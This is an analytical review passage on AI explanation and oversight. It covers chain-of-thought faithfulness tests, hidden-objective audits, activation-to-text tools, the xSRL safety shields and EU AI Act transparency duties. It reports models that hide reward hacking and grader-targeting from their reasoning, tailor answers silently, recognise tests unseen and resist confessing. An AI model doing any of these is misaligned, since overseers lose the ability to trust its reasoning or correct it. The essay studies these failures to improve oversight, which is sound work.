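Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought can serve as a local explanation in plain language, with no separate method needed to produce it, but it does not always mention what the model is aiming for. In the broken-promise test, the late version of o3 often wrote about choosing what the grader rewarded. In other tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. This means that in at least 7% of transcripts, a model took such actions without mentioning the grader.

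Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by asking a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention the hint. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with six types of hint, and found that models often mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they used it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that in the same study, reinforcement learning based on outcomes made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. It also reports that models that exploited flaws in their reward generally didn't mention this in their reasoning.

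One defence of written reasoning is that hints are an unusually harsh test, because a model can copy a suggested answer without calculating anything and so has no need to write anything down. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. But it also cites a result in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. Readers would see an orderly argument without knowing that its later steps had no effect.

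The hint tests of 2025 also put the hint in the user's message, whereas an agent may pick up information from emails, web pages or its own stored notes. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open models to see whether the source matters. They gave each model a question on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's views. The information appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. It was either a direct summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer that preference.

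They then measured the share of answers that matched the user's preference, C, and the share of those answers whose reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, V. The rate of silent tailoring is:

silent tailoring = C × (1 − V)

If half the answers matched the preference and the decision appeared in the reasoning for 60% of those, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between the two sources ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. Instructing them to name the source of any relevant information narrowed the gap in silent tailoring for seven models, but for Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because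 it became less open about information in the user's message.

Some of these answers may have matched the user's preference by coincidence. Each preference had only two sides, and between 43% and 58% of answers matched in each condition, about what guessing would produce. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the same model had not taken a firm side without the information. This reduces the problem, but a model could still take a firm side at random. If models ignored tool output more often than the user's message, more of the matches with tool output would be coincidences, with no decision that could appear in the reasoning. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain. It also depends partly on the language model that judged the reasoning, although the overall pattern was the same with a second judge.

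Gema and colleagues also measured whether the reasoning helped a reader, in this case another language model, detect tailored answers. For the stronger of two such monitors, GPT-5.6-Luna, adding the reasoning to the transcript produced a detectable benefit only when the preference was in the user's message, where a reader was most likely to expect an influence. This comparison of detection with and without the reasoning is close to the one Gyevnar and Towers want for explanations given to people.

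The defence that models write faithfully when they need to may also weaken as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect measures: how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what their reasoning looks like. Models that were better at predicting text before reinforcement learning, and models with certain changes in architecture, could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

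### Searching for a hidden objective

Written reasoning is especially unhelpful if a model has learned to conceal something. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could discover a hidden objective. They trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models (features that a reward model scores too highly) and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

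Three of the four teams found it. Between them, they used prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many features that people can try to label. The team that failed could only send the model questions and read its answers, without access to its parameters or training data.

The result shows that people can validate a language model in the demanding sense of finding a fault they were not told about. It is less clear how much the explanations of the network's activity contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data. A developer auditing its own model would normally have that data, but an outside inspector might not. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who later released a replica of the model for other researchers, say that methods from the exercise informed audits of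 production models.

Four teams and one model are too few to compare tools. *AuditBench* (2026) therefore provides 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. None of the models reveals its behaviour when asked directly. Another language model, acting as an investigator, examined them with different sets of tools. Tools for reading the network's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that used other language models to generate varied questions for the model being examined.

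Some tools that worked well alone did not improve the investigator's results. A tool can produce a useful clue that the investigator fails to follow up, just as most people in Anderson and colleagues' experiment saw the faulty reward bars without recognising the fault. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to catch than those that had learned it from demonstrations, and further training against confessing made detection harder. A success rate measured on one kind of planted fault may therefore be a poor guide to success on other kinds, or on faults that arise by accident. Like EvalXRL, the benchmark contains no sound models.

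### Translating a network's activity into text

A newer tool gave investigators more help. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate a network's activity into ordinary sentences. They use two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a list of numbers describing the activity at some point in the network and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers:

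activity → description → reconstructed activity

Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original activity. If the same method could describe the delivery robot's network at a fork, and that network's activity represented a wet ramp, a description that omitted the ramp would make the activity harder to reconstruct. Training would therefore favour verbaliser descriptions that include the ramp.

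But the training directly rewards only accurate reconstruction, not descriptions that are true or easy to understand. A false detail could survive if it didn't make the reconstruction less accurate, and the two copies could in principle give familiar words meanings that only they share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main findings with independent methods.

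In an automated test, investigators with this tool were better than those without it at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which the successful human teams of 2025 had been able to search. Anthropic also used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases where the model's activity indicated that it recognised a test, though its output did not mention this. This matters for validation because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.6 was a real product and, unlike the models in *AuditBench*, had no deliberately planted faults.

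Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact. This has proved difficult, while translating a network's activity into text has proved more tractable. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

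Lindsey gives two practical reasons for the change. Investigators increasingly need to know what a model was processing when it misbehaved, such as when Claude attacked real computer systems during security tests. Written reasoning is also becoming less useful for finding this out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already monitors its deployed models partly with tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

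## The argument that transparency makes agents safer and more ethical

Anthropic monitors its models in the hope that seeing what a model is processing will let people stop it from doing harm. Cheng and colleagues make a similar claim for XRL in general, that greater transparency contributes to safer, more robust and more ethically aligned systems. But an explanation does not change an agent, so it makes the agent safer only if a person or a program uses it to prevent harm, which depends on several conditions.

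### From an explanation to a safer agent

Suppose a building manager is about to approve the delivery robot, whose penalty for a fall is 20 when it should be 60. An explanation can prevent the extra falls only if six steps succeed.

| Step | Success | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is faithful | It shows that the robot accepts a 5% chance of a fall to save two steps | A surrogate tree copies the robot's steering but gets its choice of route wrong |
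| The right person sees it | The manager receives it before approving the robot | It stays in the engineers' debugging software |
| That person understands it | The manager grasps that the robot treats a fall as no worse than 20 extra steps | The manager sees only "6 against 5" |
| They recognise the fault | The manager knows what repairs and broken parcels cost | The manager has no idea what a fall costs |
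| They have the power to act | The manager can reject the robot or have its reward changed | Head office has already signed the contract |
| They act well | The supplier raises the penalty to 60, then retrains and retests the robot | The manager bans the robot from every ramp, including perfectly safe ones |

Each step depends on the earlier ones, so the chance that the explanation leads to a safer robot is a product:

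chance of benefit = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Each p is the chance that a step succeeds if all the previous ones have. If every step succeeds 90% of the time, the explanation works only 53% of the time. If the manager has no power to act, p₅ is 0 and so is the product, however good the explanation is. A failed step can also leave people worse off than no explanation would. For example, a reassuring but inaccurate explanation might persuade the manager to skip a trial on the ramp that would have exposed the fault.

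Experiments have found weak points at different steps of this argument. In Anderson and colleagues' study, only about 14% of the people who saw reward bars showed that they understood the fault on display. Unsafe advice still influenced the doctors in Festor and colleagues' study, although they recognised most of it as unsafe.

Researchers who want safer agents should therefore work on the weakest step, which may not be the explanation. Suppose 14% of people recognise a fault, the explanation is faithful 90% of the time, and the other steps always succeed. Making the explanation always faithful would raise the chance of benefit from about 13% to 14%, while doubling the share of people who recognise the fault would raise it to about 25%.

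### xSRL and the safety of a repaired agent

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, make a bold version of the claim, since their subtitle calls safety "a product of explainability". Their method trains two additional networks to evaluate a finished policy. One estimates the future reward from each action, and the other estimates the future cost of breaking safety rules:

Q_risk(s, a) = expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

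The cost c is zero at any step where the agent breaks no rule. If a fall had a cost of 1 and γ were 1, the delivery robot's Q_risk at the fork would be 0.05 for the short route and 0 for the long one.

The method then groups similar states and draws the policy as a graph, with groups of states as nodes and actions as arrows. The graph comes from CAPS, the team's earlier method, which also labels each node in English. xSRL adds the average risk and expected reward at each node, so a reader can see where the agent is in danger as well as what it tends to do.

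The team also used Q_risk to repair agents without retraining them. When an agent chooses an action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold, a shield replaces it with an action from a separate safety policy trained only to avoid breaking the rules. Because this shield relies on a learned estimate of risk, it offers no guarantee comparable to that of the shields Rieder and colleagues explained, which calculate risk from a known model of the world.

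Shefin and colleagues tested agents that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, while a simulated attacker interfered with some of their actions. An attack rate of 50% reduced the unprotected agent's safety by about 72% but had little effect on the best of the protected agents, which used a separate safety policy.

This improves safety, but nobody had to read an explanation to achieve it. The shield uses Q_risk directly, and the safety policies came from earlier work on safe reinforcement learning. It is still useful that the same calculation supports both the explanation and the repair. Researchers could test the subtitle's claim by giving some developers the graph and others only recordings of the agent's failures, then comparing the safety of the agents they repaired.

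The graphs were also not very faithful. They correctly predicted 63.4% of the original agent's actions, 42.8% when it was under attack, and only 32% to 34% for the three protected agents. For the safest agent, they identified which of its two policies was active 59.2% of the time, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Shefin and colleagues describe the error in the risk estimates as below 33.5%, but their results show this in only one of five cases. In the other four, the error ranged from 43.1% to 62.8%.

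Their user study had 270 participants, divided equally among three types of explanation and three ways of protecting the agent. Everyone watched videos of the agent succeeding without an attack, failing under attack, and succeeding under attack with protection. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why it had chosen an action, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also had to pick the safer of two agents, one protected and one not. The last column below averages the results for the three kinds of protection.

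| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and reward values for single moments | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| CAPS graph | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| xSRL (graph with risk and reward values) | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

Both graphs did better than the separate values. But adding risk to the graph made no difference to people's answers about unprotected agents, where they most needed to notice danger, and did not help them choose the safer agent. For protected agents, xSRL's lead over the CAPS graph was 10 answers out of 270. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, even if all the answers were independent. The lead may be larger, because a more detailed set of results conflicts with these figures and gives the CAPS graph only 40.2% for one protected agent, which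 would lower its average to 64.5%.

Every participant received some explanation and saw one agent fail and another succeed. The study therefore cannot show how much the graphs added to the videos. It also did not test the last two steps of the chain, because participants could not change the agent.

### What an explanation can contribute to ethics

An explanation can reveal that the delivery robot treats a fall as no worse than 20 extra steps, which is a one-minute delay if each step takes three seconds. A manager who knows what a broken robot costs would see at once that this penalty is too low. Someone who only watched the robot would see that it often uses the ramp, but not how much risk of falling it accepts to save time.

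The explanation doesn't settle how large the penalty for a fall should be. The figure of 60 covers repairs and broken parcels, but a falling robot could also injure somebody, so another manager might want a penalty of 200. On a ramp with a 2% chance of a fall, the short route is worth 10 − 3 − 1.2 = 5.8 with a penalty of 60, and 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 with a penalty of 200. The long route is worth 5, so a robot with the lower penalty takes the ramp and a robot with the higher one takes the long route. An explanation could describe both robots perfectly without giving any reason to prefer one. People have to decide how much delay they would accept to avoid an injury, and who gets a say in that decision, because the company benefits from faster deliveries while the people on the ramp bear much of the risk.

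Supporters of the ethical claim could plausibly reply that people make better judgements when they can see the trade-off. Few designers would deliberately equate a fall with a minute's delay, but they could easily do so by accident while adjusting the rewards to make training work. An explanation would give designers and anyone who disagreed with them an accurate starting point for choosing a better figure.

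The argument also depends on what "ethically aligned" means. It could mean accountability, which requires an identifiable person or organisation to answer for a decision and accept the consequences. If the robot falls and hurts somebody, an explanation might show that its sensors worked and that it took the ramp because of the low penalty. Investigators would then look at whoever chose the penalty, but they would still need a record of who that was, and some authority would need the power to impose consequences.

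Explanations are more directly useful for contestability, the ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it and have it changed. Suppose a tenant's parcels stop arriving because the robot avoids the only ramp to their door. If the explanation is that the robot's records put its chance of falling on the ramp at 12%, the tenant can point out that builders repaired the ramp last week. With only a saliency map of the ramp, they would not know to make that argument. Even with the right explanation, they need somebody who will listen and can correct the records.

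Most readers would probably take ethical alignment to mean agreement with human values, which is the goal that explanations serve least directly. Explanations can expose a disagreement between an agent and the people around it, but somebody then has to change the agent. Cheng and colleagues describe training on human feedback as essential for aligning language models with people's preferences and ethical guidelines, but they add that it makes the models harder to explain, because researchers poorly understand how it affects the network. A method can therefore bring a model closer to people's preferences while leaving them less able to see how it works.

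### Objections to explanation as a route to safety

A plausible explanation may persuade people without informing them. In a study by Towers and colleagues, for example, participants gave confident but mostly wrong answers about saliency maps. Explanations can also encourage people to over-rely on an agent. Defenders of XRL can reply that this is a reason to test explanations, not to abandon them. Before relying on an explanation, a company could check whether it helps people tell faulty agents from sound ones. This is a good reply for explanations that have passed such a test, but Saulières found that most XRL papers include no user study.

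Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should use interpretable models from the start. If an explanation always matched an opaque model, nobody would need the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its readers may not know which. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful quantities. Cheng and colleagues partly agree, since they consider methods that make the model itself readable especially valuable in healthcare and autonomous driving.

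Rudin's advice is easiest to follow when a few meaningful numbers describe the agent's state. It is harder when the agent uses camera images, because even readable rules need a neural network to identify the objects in the picture. Rejecting every opaque agent could mean giving up some useful systems, although that may be the right decision where a mistake could kill somebody. An interpretable policy also guarantees only the first step of the chain. The delivery robot's rule, "take the ramp if the chance of a fall is below 10%", is completely faithful, but somebody still has to notice that 10% is too high.

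Others may argue that testing and formal guarantees can make agents safe without explanation. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown they work. Similarly, more varied training greatly reduced the *CoinRun* agent's fault, and a shield can block dangerous actions regardless of why the agent chose them.

Testing requires many trips when failures are rare, however. If the chance of a fall on each trip is p, the chance of n trips in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the robot falls on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips, a company would need about 3,000 trips without a fall, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. For a rate of 1 in a million, it would need about 3 million. These figures also assume that future trips will resemble the tests. An explanation might reveal that the robot depends on the colour of the ramp's edge, in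 which case the company could test it on a repainted ramp. Guarantees have a similar limitation, because somebody has to choose the rule and check the model of the world behind it. Used this way, an explanation helps people decide what to test or prove, and the evidence of safety comes from the test or proof.

Explanations can also help attackers by revealing an agent's weaknesses, so developers may need to limit who can see the most detailed ones.

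### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains duties that resemble several steps in the chain. Articles 13 and 14 apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two main groups. The first consists of the uses listed in Annex III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services as examples. The second consists of certain products and product safety components covered by the laws in Annex I. Article 86 covers most of the first group but not the second.

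| Article | Who it is meant to help | What it requires | When it takes practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Deployers, the organisations that use a system | Enough transparency to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 for Annex III; 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| 14 | People who oversee the system | The means to understand, monitor, override and stop it | The same dates |
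| 86 | People affected by a decision | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 December 2027 |

Under the European Commission's *Article 13* text, a system's instructions must state its purpose, its expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous. They must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". The article does not require an explanation of every action or a policy that people can read.

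Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limitations, notice when something is wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The provider, usually the developer, must also enable them to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system. Awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting where people use it cause over-reliance.

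Article 86 is mainly about letting people contest decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It excludes systems in the Annex III category for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, it is unlikely to have much practical impact beside the similar right in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

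The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation about the original proposal, explained that the article has no practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply. The same reasoning holds for the final law, which also postpones those rules. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

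The delivery robot might not fall directly under Articles 13 and 14. If it counts as machinery, the Omnibus moves most of the relevant requirements to the EU's machinery law, where equivalent rules must apply by 2 August 2028. The company would also have to work out which parts of the robot count as safety components. A shield intended to prevent injuries probably would count, but software intended only to make deliveries more efficient does not. In either case, a person hurt on the ramp could not use Article 86 to demand an explanation, because that right covers only systems listed in Annex III.

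No XRL method can satisfy these articles by itself. Articles 13 and 14 set requirements for a whole system, including its instructions and controls, and Article 86 places a duty on the organisation that made the decision. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explainability techniques as one contribution to meeting Article 13. A graph like xSRL's might help an operator notice a dangerous state, as Article 14 requires, but a graph that predicts only a third of an agent's actions would be a poor basis for deciding when to override the agent. A provider relying on such a graph would have better evidence for its case if it tested the graph on the operators who will oversee the system, using both faulty and sound agents.
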